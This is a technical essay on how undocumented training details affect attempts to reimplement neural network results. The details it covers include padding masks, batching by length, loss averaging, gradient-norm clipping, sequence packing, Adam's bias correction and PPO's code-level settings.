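*Effects of padding on LSTMs and CNNs* (Reddy and Reddy, 2019) shows how much padding can harm a recurrent network. Reddy and Reddy trained a four-layer LSTM to label tweets as positive or negative, padding every tweet to 93 positions, the length of the longest. They describe no mask. The LSTM labeled 80.3% of the test tweets correctly when the padding came before the tweet, but 50.1%, which is chance, when the padding came after. With the padding after, the network had to carry what it had read through dozens of padding symbols before giving an answer. It also scored 50.0% on its training data, so it had learned nothing, although Reddy and Reddy thought it had begun to overfit after its sixth epoch. A convolutional network, which looks for short patterns and has no running memory, scored about 75% either way.

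Batching by length would have made this failure hard to see. In a batch where every tweet has 12 or 13 words, the LSTM reads at most one padding symbol before it makes its prediction. Song and colleagues padded each batch to its longest sequence and found 23.1% padding in random batches and 0.4% in batches grouped by length. Someone who reimplements a model with the same missing mask but uses random batches could therefore lose accuracy to a bug that barely affected the original.

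Grouping by length also reduces the effect of a missing loss mask. In the example with four sentences, padding would account for 54% of the loss terms in the single mixed batch and 19% in the two grouped ones. Much of the training would go toward predicting padding, which is easy, so the average loss would look better than it should.

Grouping sentences by length can hide a missing padding mask during training, but the bug can reappear in testing, where programs often mix lengths. Morishita and colleagues avoided this risk by scoring one sentence at a time. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) added up to 128 unmasked padding symbols before each prompt to ten chat models. The answers of two Llama 2 models and a small Qwen model got much worse from four symbols on. When asked whether it was human, the smaller Llama 2 model gave an empty reply after eight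 symbols and gibberish after sixteen. Google's Gemma models were barely affected. All ten models had been trained with masks, so the test only covers masks left out after training. According to Himelstein and colleagues, omitting one argument in Hugging Face's library is enough to leave out the mask.

The problem that recurrent networks have with padding has returned in some newer designs. *MaBERT* (2026) combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry a running state along the text much as an LSTM does. Its representations of the same sentence differed more as padding increased, until its designers added masking around those layers. Without that masking, the model scored lower on every task they tested.

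### Batches that are not random samples

The gradient of a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient over all the data. A batch of equal-length sentences estimates the gradient for sentences of that length, which may differ. Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the variance of single-sentence gradients within one length and $\sigma_b^2$ the variance of the average gradient between lengths. For batches of $B$ sentences,

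$$\text{random: }\frac{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_b^2}{B},\qquad\text{grouped: }\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{B}.$$

If length accounts for a tenth of the total variance and $B=64$, grouped batches have about seven times the variance of random ones. A larger batch reduces the variance of random batches in proportion, but it can't reduce $\sigma_b^2$ in grouped ones. The differences between batches cancel over an epoch if every sentence has the same weight, but individual steps are still noisier.

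Sentence length is related to content. Morishita and colleagues found that short sentences in their data tended to share words, and they think this is why training was less stable with some kinds of sorting.

The mismatch is worst when length correlates with the label. Baillargeon, Cossette and Lamontagne (2022), in *Preventing RNN from Using Sequence Length as a Feature*, encountered it when they trained a recurrent network to identify catastrophic insurance claims. Those files averaged 300 notes, compared with 50 for ordinary claims. If the files were grouped by length, nearly every batch would consist of one kind of claim. Each update would then push all predictions toward that kind, and a later batch of the other kind would push them back.

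Baillargeon and colleagues tested how readily an LSTM uses length as a feature. They first trained it to sort sequences of random numbers into two classes that only length could distinguish. It scored 50% when the classes had the same range of lengths, 71% when half of the two ranges overlapped, 95% when a tenth did, and 100% when they didn't overlap.

Baillargeon and colleagues then trained two LSTMs to classify Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. The first, trained on all 3.6 million training reviews, classified 94.7% of the test reviews correctly. The second, trained only on negative reviews of at least 90 tokens (words or pieces of words) and positive reviews of at most 79, classified 53.2% correctly. Its accuracy was 100% on test reviews that fit the same length pattern and 7.0% on those that reversed it, with short negative reviews and long positive ones. Cutting or repeating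 the text of the reversed reviews to match the training pattern raised accuracy on them to 90.4%. Adding weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, raised the second model's accuracy on all the test reviews from 53.2% to 76.6%.

The length gap in that training data was artificial. In the full data, the median negative review is only 11 tokens longer than the median positive one, and the LSTM trained on the full data scored above 92% on all the test sets. The experiment shows what a recurrent network can learn from length, but it didn't vary the batching, so it doesn't show what grouping adds. Anyone who reimplements a classifier could still check whether length predicts the label before batching by length.

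### The number and order of updates

Johansen and colleagues filled each batch to a fixed number of cells, counting padding. With this method, random batches contain less text than batches grouped by length. If a dataset had the proportions of the four example sentences, a batch of 50,000 cells would hold about 40,000 real characters when grouped and 23,000 when random, so an epoch of random batches would take 1.75 times as many updates. A learning-rate schedule written as a number of updates would then finish after little more than half as many passes over the data, even if the reader had copied every number in the paper.

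When a batch is limited by its number of words, the number of sentences per update also varies. Words in the same sentence depend on one another, so a batch of 41 long sentences is probably a less varied sample than a batch of 411 short ones with the same number of words, yet both get the same learning rate. This may not matter much in practice, since Morishita and colleagues saw no large difference between measuring batches in sentences and in words.

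Shuffling the finished batches takes one line of code. Without it, the model sees the shortest sentences first and the longest last in every epoch. This amounts to a curriculum, a planned order of training examples. Some researchers use such an order deliberately. For example, SortaGrad, a method from the speech-recognition system Deep Speech 2, presents short recordings first, but only in the first epoch.

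To test the effect of order alone, Song and colleagues kept the same sequences together in every batch and changed only the order of the batches. They trained each version with eight seeds and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely symbols the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Random order gave a perplexity of 32.8. Putting short batches first in the first epoch made no detectable difference. Short-to-long order in every epoch raised perplexity by 0.65, and long-to-short order raised it by 2.9, both far more than the variation between seeds. One likely reason is that every epoch then ends with many updates on sequences from one end of the length range, just before the model is scored. Failing to shuffle the batches may do more harm than failing to group sentences by length.

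### Unequal weights for words

The loss function combines the errors on individual tokens into one number, and when sentences differ in length, there is more than one way to average them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives an example with answers of 5 and 10 tokens whose total losses are 14 and 19. Averaging over all the tokens gives 33/15 = 2.2. Averaging within each answer first gives (2.8 + 1.9)/2 = 2.35. The second method gives each token in the short answer twice as much weight as a token in the long answer.

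Grouping by length can cause the same imbalance between batches. If the program averages the loss over the words in each batch, every word has weight $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of real words in the batch. With the four example sentences in two grouped batches, a word in a short sentence has weight 1/12 and a word in a long one has weight 1/80, a ratio of 6.7. If the 5-word sentence is instead batched with the 50-word one, and the 7-word sentence with the 30-word one, the weights are 1/55 and 1/37, a ratio of only 1.5.

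Song and colleagues found this effect in their speech model, where symbols from the shortest quarter of the sequences had 2.87 times the weight of those from the longest quarter in grouped batches. Grouping in the first epoch lowered perplexity by 0.175. The gain vanished when they divided the loss by the same constant in every batch, so that all symbols counted equally. Another way of converting speech into symbols, which produced sequences of nearly equal length, gave equal weights and no gain either. The improvement from grouping therefore seems to have come mostly from the extra weight on short sequences, a side effect that few readers would think to reproduce.

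### The accumulation fault of 2024

The same averaging error sat for years in widely used training libraries. It involved gradient accumulation, which is supposed to give the same result as processing the whole batch at once. With two micro-batches that have total losses $S_1$ and $S_2$ over $n_1$ and $n_2$ words, the program should calculate the left-hand formula, but the libraries calculated the one on the right:

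$$\frac{S_1+S_2}{n_1+n_2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S_1}{n_1}+\frac{S_2}{n_2}\right).$$

These are equal when $n_1=n_2$. If each of the four example sentences is its own micro-batch, a word in the 5-word sentence counts ten times as much as a word in the 50-word sentence.

According to Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a post by Daniel and Michael Han, who develop a training library, one researcher noticed the discrepancy in 2021 and another rediscovered it in October 2024. The Hans kept 16 sequences per update but varied how they split them, and more splitting always gave a higher training loss. When they summed the losses without dividing, the curves coincided, which showed that the division caused the difference. Within days they had worked with Hugging Face on a fix for its library. Their proof that the faulty version always gives a higher loss assumes that every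 sequence has the same total loss regardless of length. If every word has the same loss, the two formulas agree, and if words in long sequences have higher losses, the faulty version gives a lower loss.

The fault affected at least one major open project, a recipe for fine-tuning language models (training them further on a smaller dataset). *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that models trained with the project's own code did worse than models trained elsewhere, and traces the gap largely to this averaging. The project switched to a summed loss and retuned the learning rate, because summing changes the size of the gradient.

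Later measurements suggest that the harm from this fault is modest. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found the same averaging fault in three other training frameworks, two of which still had it in April 2026. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics with three seeds per version. Fixing only the averaging raised the average score from 48.3 to 49.1, which is within the variation between seeds. Fixing only a separate bug, which discarded part of every accumulated gradient, raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0.

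The fault can also come back with a custom loss function. According to *Gradient accumulation*, a page in Hugging Face's current documentation, the trainer now divides the loss by the number of predicted tokens across all micro-batches, but such a function has to apply that count itself. Otherwise the trainer divides by the number of micro-batches, as before.

Weighting sentences equally isn't a mistake in itself. In reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own scored answers, developers choose between the two averages on purpose. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to that kind of training, describes two runs that differ only in the line of code that averages the loss. One model drifts toward concise answers and the other toward rambling ones.

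### How clipping and length interact

Gradient-norm clipping treats short and long sentences differently once they are in separate batches. Suppose the loss is a sum over words. Split each word's gradient into a part $\mu$ that all words share and a random part with variance $s^2$. For a batch of $n$ words, the gradient norm is then roughly

$$\|g\|\approx\sqrt{n^2\|\mu\|^2+n\,s^2}.$$

A batch of 50-word sentences has ten times as many words as a batch with the same number of 5-word sentences. If the words' gradients point the same way, the gradient norm is ten times as large. If they are unrelated, the norm is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times as large. Real batches should fall between the two.

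If the gradients align, for example, the short batch might have a gradient norm of 2 and the long one a norm of 20. With a threshold of 5, clipping leaves the short batch's gradient unchanged and scales the long batch's gradient to a quarter of its size, so each word in a long sentence has a quarter of the influence it would have without clipping. If the gradients are unrelated, the long batch's gradient has a norm of 6.3, and clipping scales it to 79% of that.

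A random batch that is half short and half long sentences has a gradient norm of 11, which clipping cuts to 5. Clipping shrinks the contributions of short and long sentences by the same factor, so the long ones still supply 20/22, or 91%, of the update. When batches are grouped by length, the two updates have norms of 2 and 5, so the long sentences supply only 5/7, or 71%, of the total movement.

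Sutskever and colleagues used a similar setup, with a loss summed over words, batches grouped by length and a gradient-norm limit of 5. A reader who kept the limit but dropped the grouping would probably give long sentences more influence than they had in the original run, and nothing in the training log would look wrong.

If the program averages over words instead of summing, the formula for the norm becomes $\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2+s^2/n}$. The norm is largest for batches with few words, so clipping shrinks the gradients from short sentences more. This partly offsets the extra weight that batch averaging gives those sentences.

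Adam doesn't remove the unevenness, because it cancels a rescaling of the gradient only when the rescaling is the same at every step. Johansen and colleagues trained with Adam, grouped sentences by length and clipped the gradient norm at 1. Song and colleagues clipped at 1 with AdamW. Neither team varied the threshold, so their results can't show how much the combination matters.

### Packing in large language models

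Developers of large language models have mostly replaced grouping by length with packing, which joins several texts end to end to fill a sequence of fixed length. *NSP* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) calls packing the standard choice for training on long texts. Padding would be very wasteful in that setting, because about 94% of samples in the data the paper examines had fewer than 8,000 tokens, while 0.12% had more than 128,000. *K2-V2* (2025), which documents an open language model, reports that in fine-tuning with sequences of 65,536 tokens, one sample per sequence would have meant more than 95% padding. Packing left less than 0.004%, or under three tokens per sequence.

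Packing avoids most of the side effects of grouping, because every batch has the same number of tokens and can mix long texts with short ones. Limozin and colleagues think the averaging fault got into fine-tuning software because its developers reused code from pretraining, where packing makes the token counts equal and the two formulas agree. In fine-tuning, answers differ in length, so the fault affected almost every step.

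But packing needs a mask too, because the texts in a packed sequence attend to one another unless the code restricts attention to each text (*HSAP*, 2026). The code also has to restart the position numbers at each text, so that the model treats it as a new sequence. A paper that mentions packing may leave out both details, along with the rule for texts that are too long. The *K2-V2* developers skipped such texts in fine-tuning, which changes the training data.

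Packing isn't always better for small datasets. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, compares a model fine-tuned with packing to one fine-tuned without it. The examples were short, so the team packed at most ten into each sequence to avoid having very few updates. The average scores were similar, but the packed version was worse at generating text, and the team dropped packing. The paper suggests that packing made the updates less varied, and that some examples always appeared together in the same order.

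Length batching is now used mainly where sequences are fairly short or where developers want to keep each example separate. *Hierarchical Balance Packing* (2025) lists sorting by length as one of three ways to form fine-tuning batches, but reports that packing uses the processors more fully than sorting does at lengths such as 128,000 tokens. Speech researchers also still use length batching, so Song and colleagues set out to separate its effects in 2026.

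## Controlled experiments on clipping and batch composition

Song and colleagues changed one thing at a time and trained every version with eight seeds, so they could separate the effect of batch order from that of unequal word weights. Few experiments on clipping or length grouping are as careful. The largest clipping experiment, from 2017, used small recurrent networks. Most tests on Transformers compare a single run of each version, and some change several settings at once.

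### Clipping in 50,000 sequence taggers

Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Optimal Hyperparameters for Deep LSTM-Networks for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, trained more than 50,000 networks on five tasks that involve labeling the words of a sentence: marking parts of speech, phrases (chunking), names, events, and all mentions of entities such as people and places. They scored parts of speech by accuracy and the other tasks by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels the network finds.

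To test one setting, they drew random values for the others, such as the optimizer and the layer sizes, and trained the network once with each option. For gradient-norm clipping, which they call gradient normalization, the options were no clipping and thresholds of 1, 3, 5 and 10. They repeated this for 84 to 109 configurations per task, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky combination of other settings, and much of the seed variation averages out.

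Gradient-norm clipping helped on all five tasks. Leaving it out was the best option in 5.6% of the 492 configurations, compared with the 20% expected if all five options were equally good. The typical loss from leaving it out ranged from 0.29 points for chunking to 0.82 for part-of-speech tagging. (The summary in Reimers and Gurevych's long report puts the low end at 0.45, but the detailed results and the 2017 conference version, *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, have 0.29.) The threshold mattered little. A threshold of 1 was best most often, in 30.5% of cases, but the median differences between thresholds never exceeded 0.21 points.

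These medians understate the worst cases. Across the configurations for part-of-speech tagging, accuracy had a standard deviation of 25.6 points without clipping and about 2.5 points with it. For chunking, the figures were 10.7 and 0.9. Spreads that large mean some unclipped networks failed outright. Many of those networks probably used plain SGD, which often failed to converge when Reimers and Gurevych compared optimizers. Clipping barely changed the spread for names and events. It seems to have given most networks a modest gain and kept a few from failing, which fits the theory that its main benefit under heavy-tailed noise is fewer bad runs.

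Clipping by value, by contrast, brought no significant improvement at any of the same four thresholds. Leaving it out was best in 21.2% of configurations, about what chance would give. But the thresholds were probably too loose to affect training. In a network with 100,000 parameters and a gradient norm of 10, a typical entry is about 0.03. Capping each entry at 1 leaves such a gradient unchanged, while a norm limit of 1 cuts it to a tenth of its length. Pascanu and colleagues found that the two methods behave similarly, and Reimers and Gurevych tried no value threshold below 1. A reimplementer who reads "we clipped at 1" as clipping by value could therefore end up effectively training without clipping.

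Word embeddings and dropout mattered more. Switching between published sets of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input, changed accuracy at tagging parts of speech by up to 4.97 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved results by up to 1.98 points. The choice between two software libraries for the underlying calculations made almost no difference.

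The networks were small, with at most 125 units per layer in each direction for most tests, and the part-of-speech data was cut to 500 sentences to make the task harder. The published results also pool all optimizers, so they don't show whether clipping helped Adam less than SGD, as theory predicts.

### How many runs a half-point gain needs

Gains of this size are hard to detect in a single comparison, because seed variation is about as large. Reimers and Gurevych trained each of 1,830 configurations twice, changing only the seed. The median difference between the two runs was 0.17 to 0.72 points, depending on the task. One network scored 82.5 on the entities task with one seed and 74.3 with another.

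These differences indicate how many runs a fair test needs. If scores vary around their average with standard deviation $\sigma$ in a bell-shaped way, the difference between two runs has a median size of about $0.954\,\sigma$. For names, a median of 0.38 gives $\sigma\approx0.40$. A standard calculation then gives the number of runs $n$ that each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level:

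$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For a gain of half a point on names, $n$ is about 10, so the whole test takes 20 runs.

| Task | Median loss without norm clipping | Median difference between two seeds | Largest difference between two seeds | Runs per version to detect 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.82 | 0.17 | 1.55 | 2 |
| Chunking | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 2 |
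| Names | 0.44 | 0.38 | 2.59 | 10 |
| Entities | 0.58 | 0.72 | 8.23 | 36 |
| Events | 0.59 | 0.43 | 1.73 | 13 |

The formula gives too few runs when the number is very small, because the experimenter also has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same runs. When it gives 2 runs, using 4 would be safer.

The assumption of a normal distribution fits well except at the extremes. It predicts that one pair of runs in twenty should differ by more than 2.9 times the median difference, and the measured multiple is between 2.8 and 3.0 for every task except parts of speech. But the 8.23-point difference on entities is nearly eight standard deviations out, which should essentially never happen under this assumption, so a few runs must go wrong in some other way. One failure of that size among ten runs would move their average by 0.8 points, more than the gain from clipping. Comparing medians avoids this problem.

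Most people who rebuild a model compare one run with clipping to one run without. If the true gain is the median in the table, the unclipped run would still do better than the clipped one about 22% of the time on names and 29% on entities.

### Clipping in Transformers

Popel and Bojar (2018), in *Training Tips for the Transformer Model*, tested clipping on English-to-Czech translation with up to 58 million sentence pairs. On eight GPUs, raising the learning-rate setting from their toolkit's default of 0.20 to 0.30 made BLEU collapse to almost zero after two hours. With a gradient-norm limit of 1.0, they could train at 0.40, but 0.60 still failed. Longer warmup, a slower initial rise in the learning rate, also prevented the collapse. None of these stable runs beat the default in BLEU.

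Clipping therefore widened the range of usable learning rates without improving the best result. A reimplementation that omitted it would have performed just as well at a learning rate of 0.20 but collapsed at 0.40. The collapse would be obvious, unlike the half-point losses in the tagging experiments.

Li, Zhang and He (2021), in *The Stability-Efficiency Dilemma*, tested clipping on a much larger model, a 1.5-billion-parameter reproduction of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 trained on public data. All their main runs limited the gradient norm to 1.0, yet the loss still jumped repeatedly when they used large batches and a high learning rate. Tighter limits made the jumps smaller and rarer, but even the tightest didn't remove them all. Li and colleagues think this is because clipping bounds each gradient, but Adam's running average of squared gradients can still build up in particular entries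 over many steps.

A small test from February 2026 is closer to what an ordinary reimplementer might do. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32b*, Thomas trained two models of about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (163 million parameters) on 3.26 billion tokens each, one with clipping and one without. The unclipped run had shown three sudden jumps in loss, which Thomas suspected were caused by exploding gradients.

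Thomas chose the threshold by looking at typical gradient norms, much as Pascanu and colleagues recommend. In a four-minute trial, the largest norms ranged from about 1.1 to a little over 3, so the common threshold of 1 would have clipped gradients almost all the time. Thomas set the threshold at 3.5. On a short run, this gave the same loss curve as no clipping, which confirmed that the threshold did not affect ordinary updates.

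In the full run, clipping lowered the loss on held-out text from 3.692 to 3.678, or about 0.4%, which equals a 1.4% drop in perplexity. The clipped run still had two small jumps in loss. With one run per version and no measure of seed variation for this model, the gain could be due to chance. Thomas initially published a gain of 0.065, because of a wrong figure for the unclipped model, and later corrected it to 0.014.

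To save time, both of Thomas's runs did part of their arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, and the library component that makes this work skips any update whose gradient contains an infinite or undefined value. Thomas noticed this only because the log showed an infinite gradient norm in a run that had nevertheless continued. The standard PyTorch clipping function doesn't provide this protection, because by default it returns unusable gradients when the norm is infinite. The "unclipped" run was therefore partially protected, and the experiment measured only the benefit of limiting very large but finite gradients. Someone who rebuilt such a model with ordinary 32-bit numbers would lose this protection without changing anything that a paper would normally mention.

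### Batch composition in translation and tagging

Morishita and colleagues made the most direct comparison of ways to form batches. They measured how well an LSTM learned with random batches and with each of the four sorting rules they had timed, using the English–Japanese data and 4.6 million English–German sentence pairs. Every run started from the same initial parameters and shuffled the finished batches.

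With Adam, random batches and batches sorted by source length converged faster and to a lower loss than the three other sorting methods. This held for batch sizes from 8 to 64 sentences and for both language pairs. With SGD, the sorting method made little difference, except that sorting by target length alone gave unstable scores. Morishita and colleagues suggest that SGD is steadier when a batch contains similar sentences because it makes smaller changes to rarely used parameters. In their test with a second toolkit, random batches again did better with Adam than batches sorted by target and then source length.

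Their evidence has two weaknesses. First, they report learning curves instead of final scores over several seeds, and starting every run from the same parameters removes the variation due to initialization without showing how large it is. Second, the curves plot progress against the number of sentences processed, although the methods differ greatly in speed. On the English–Japanese data, 80 hours of training allows about ten passes with random batches and nearly nineteen with the fastest sorting method. With a fixed training time, the advantage of random batches could shrink or disappear.

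Even so, these results imply that an author who sorted by source length and a reader who reimplements the model with a toolkit that sorts by target length could get different scores with Adam and similar ones with SGD.

Popel and Bojar found an interaction between batch size and the limit on sentence length that they couldn't explain. Their toolkit always grouped sentences by length, so they didn't test training without grouping, but they varied the length above which it discards sentences. With batches of 1,500 tokens, dropping all sentences over 70 tokens made BLEU fall after about an hour of training, although this removed only 2.1% of the training sentences. Even limits of 150 and 200 did worse than a limit of 400. With batches of 2,000 tokens, every limit from 70 up gave the same BLEU curve as no limit.

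Their larger model was also very sensitive to batch size. It trained well with 1,450 tokens per batch, but with 1,400 its BLEU dropped after two hours and recovered only slowly. Above 1,450 the size made almost no difference. A 3% difference in a setting that many readers would round could therefore decide whether the model trains properly. The toolkit's default batch size varied by model, and Popel and Bojar advise setting it explicitly or at least writing down which default applied.

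One of the datasets in *Seq2Biseq* (Dinarelli and Grobol, 2019) contained a sentence of 198 words, and padding every other sentence in its batch to that length used too much memory. Dinarelli and Grobol tried grouping sentences by length and cutting all the text into overlapping segments of equal length, each shifted by one word. Segments worked far better on a small set of transcribed French hotel-booking dialogues. On English newspaper text, the two methods gave similar results, and Dinarelli and Grobol kept the length groups.

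This comparison changed more than the batches. Overlapping segments give the network many more training examples, each with less context, and Dinarelli and Grobol think the overlap made the network more robust on a small, noisy dataset. They also used SGD for the dialogues and Adam for the newspaper text. They give no scores for the comparison. Their results show that how a program cuts and batches sentences can matter a lot on one dataset and hardly at all on another, but they can't show that length grouping caused the loss.

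### Starting with short sequences

Speech researchers have tested batch order more than translation researchers have. In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) tested SortaGrad, their method of presenting short recordings before long ones in the first epoch, on a recurrent speech recognizer trained on 11,940 hours of English. They measured word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the system gets wrong, on 2,048 held-out recordings. They ran the test with and without batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network using their average and spread over the batch.

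| Word error rate | Random first epoch | Short-to-long first epoch | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without batch normalization | 11.96 | 10.83 | 1.13 |
| With batch normalization | 9.78 | 9.52 | 0.26 |

The length-ordered epoch produced a gain more than four times as large in the less stable network. Amodei and colleagues describe the two techniques as partial substitutes. They suspect that order helps because long recordings produce larger gradients at the same learning rate and are more likely to make a recurrent network's internal state explode early in training. If so, length order and clipping partly address the same problem. They report no repeated runs, so the smaller gain in particular may be within seed variation.

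*Building competitive direct acoustics-to-word models for English conversational speech recognition* (2017) later also reported significantly lower word error rates with recordings ordered from short to long than from long to short. But in their 2026 test of order alone, Song and colleagues found no benefit from a short-to-long first epoch. Their model used AdamW and clipping, which may already prevent the instability that ordering helped with in 2015.

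Li and colleagues applied the idea to language models. GPT-2 trains on sequences of fixed length, so it needs no padding. They started with sequences of 8 or 64 tokens and steadily lengthened them to the full 1,024. All their runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model used the same 157 billion training tokens. They counted a step as a spike if its loss was more than 1.2 times the lowest loss so far. They measured the trained models' perplexity on Wikipedia text and tested them on LAMBADA, which requires predicting a passage's last word.

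| Batch size and method | Updates | Spikes | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, full length throughout | 300,000 | 114 | 13.89 | 57.29% |
| 512, growing length | 428,000 | 0 | 13.88 | 57.89% |
| 4,096, full length throughout | 37,500 | 1,381 | 14.76 | 55.06% |
| 4,096, growing length | 58,800 | 0 | 13.72 | 58.47% |

With small batches, growing the length made little difference to the scores. With large batches and a learning rate four times as high, it raised LAMBADA accuracy by 3.4 points. The run with growing length took 57% more updates to get through the same amount of text, because short sequences contain fewer tokens. Li and colleagues also had to base the learning-rate schedule on tokens instead of updates, because the usual schedule gave a worse result. The 3.4 points therefore combine the effects of growing the length, the extra updates and the changed schedule.

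Another of their tests isolates the role of length better. They repeatedly trained the large model for 900 steps on 128-token sequences, then 100 steps on 1,024-token sequences. The loss jumped mostly when training switched to the long sequences, and mainly in the first 5,000 steps. Training on 128-token sequences alone was stable. Similar abrupt switches from short to long sentences can happen when a program groups sentences by length, although GPT-2's sequences have no padding and Li and colleagues didn't test grouping itself.

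Their main results come from a single seed because of the cost. In one short test, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps with five seeds at each of several learning rates, this time defining a spike as a step with a loss more than 1.5 times the previous lowest. At a learning rate of 0.0003, full-length training had about 300 spikes with each of two seeds and none with the other three, so a single-seed test would have had a 60% chance of showing no spikes. At 0.0006, all five full-length runs had spikes, and none of the runs with growing length did.

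### Tuning and a missing correction

Other omitted details follow the same pattern. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared several recurrent language models after an automatic hyperparameter search. With proper regularization (techniques such as dropout that keep a model from memorizing its training data), a standard LSTM beat newer designs that had appeared to be better. Earlier papers had compared models with different code and amounts of tuning, so part of the apparent progress came from training rather than design. A reader who rebuilds one of the newer models and tunes the LSTM baseline equally well could match its reported accuracy and still fail to reproduce the paper's main finding, that the new model beats the LSTM.

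The other case is a detail of Adam in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many researchers fine-tuned for their own tasks. The paper names Adam as the optimizer. Standard Adam corrects its running averages in the first steps, because they start at zero and are therefore too small, but BERT's released code left this correction out. Without it, step $t$ is longer than it should be by a factor of

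$$\frac{1-\beta_1^t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}.$$

With the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, the factor is 3.2 at the first step, peaks at about 6.6 around step 12, then falls to 3.2 by step 100 and 1.3 by step 1,000.

In a pretraining run of a million steps, this hardly matters. But fine-tuning on 2,500 examples for three epochs, with batches of 32, takes only about 235 steps, and every step would be at least twice as long as intended. Warmup doesn't fully solve the problem. If the learning rate rises over the first tenth of the run, it peaks at step 23, when steps are still about six times as long as intended. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Tianyi Zhang and colleagues (2020) identified the missing correction as one cause of the unstable results people were getting with small datasets, along with the practice of training for a small, fixed number of steps.

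Undocumented settings can make an original implementation worse than a reimplementation. For example, a reimplementation of BERT that followed the paper and used standard Adam would have trained the model differently from the original code, and probably better on small datasets.

### Why an experiment cannot diagnose one failed reimplementation

The effect sizes in these experiments cannot reliably show whether a missing setting explains why a reimplemented model performs worse than the original. The gain from a length-ordered epoch depended on batch normalization, and the harm from sorting by target length depended on the optimizer. The size of an effect in one model is therefore weak evidence of its size in another, and the reimplementation may differ from the original in several other undocumented ways.

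The reported accuracy may also be out of reach for reasons unrelated to missing settings. Reimers and Gurevych reran the published code of two systems for finding names in text. Ma and Hovy had reported 91.21 for their system, but 86 reruns with different seeds scored between 89.99 and 91.00, with a median of 90.64. Lample and colleagues had reported 90.94 for theirs, and 41 reruns had a median of 90.81, so the system with the lower reported score did better in a typical run. Choosing the run with the best score on development data, which is the usual practice, helped little. For Lample and colleagues' system, that run scored only 90.31 on the test data, while the run with the second-best development score reached 91.00.

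Suppose a reader rebuilds Ma and Hovy's system without clipping and scores 90.20, about a point below the paper, then adds gradient-norm clipping and scores 90.64. The gain of 0.44 equals the median that Reimers and Gurevych measured for named entity recognition, but it could be luck, since two runs that differ only in their seed typically differ by 0.38 on this task. With the seed variation measured for Ma and Hovy's code, the reader would need five or six runs of each version to be fairly sure that clipping had helped. Even if clipping did close nearly half of the gap, the rest may not come from another missing setting, because the original code also typically scores 90.64.

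Even a controlled experiment would only show that clipping helps the reader's version, not that the original authors used it. Popel and Bojar stopped training from collapsing with clipping in some runs and with longer warmup in others, and the BLEU curves were about the same after a few hours. A reader who fixed a diverging reimplementation with clipping could therefore match the results of an author who had used only warmup. The reader would need the original code or training records to find out which one the author used.

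## Controlled experiments in reinforcement learning, where details sit only in the code

Reinforcement learning researchers had the original code for PPO, a very popular algorithm, and could compare it with the paper that introduced it. They listed the details the paper left out and then switched some of them on and off.

### Policy gradients, TRPO and PPO

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error, without correct answers to copy. The network, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible action in the current situation. The program runs the policy for a while and records the rewards. A policy-gradient method then raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers it for those that led to less. The advantage $A$ of an action is the difference between the reward that followed it and the expected reward. A second network, the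 value network, usually estimates the expected reward.

The records are only a good guide to policies close to the one that produced them, so a large update can do damage. Schulman and colleagues proposed two methods that keep each update small: trust region policy optimization (TRPO) in 2015 and proximal policy optimization (PPO) in 2017. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old one. TRPO maximizes the average of $\rho A$ under a strict limit on how different the new policy's probabilities may be from the old ones. PPO drops the limit, which is expensive to enforce, and caps the gain from each action instead:

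$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, if an action has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.50, raising its probability above 0.60 does not increase PPO's clipped objective any further. This ratio clipping is separate from gradient-norm clipping, although PPO's code uses both.

### Nine details in PPO's code

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine additions in OpenAI's released PPO code that the PPO paper omits or barely describes. The code divides rewards by a running measure of their spread, standardizes observations, and clips both. It also uses a special network initialization and tanh units, lowers the learning rate during training, and limits the global gradient norm to 0.5. Finally, it uses value clipping, which limits how far the value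 network's predictions can move in one update.

Engstrom and colleagues had only enough computing power for a full ablation of four of the code-level settings: value clipping, reward scaling, initialization and the falling learning rate. They trained simulated walking robots with all 16 combinations, using five seeds for each and searching separately for its best learning rate. Without that search, a combination could have done badly only because its learning rate suited a different combination. Reward scaling, initialization and the falling learning rate each changed the results significantly, and the highest rewards required all three.

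They then trained PPO and TRPO with and without the extras, to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the extras. Each average reward below comes from at least 80 trained agents.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

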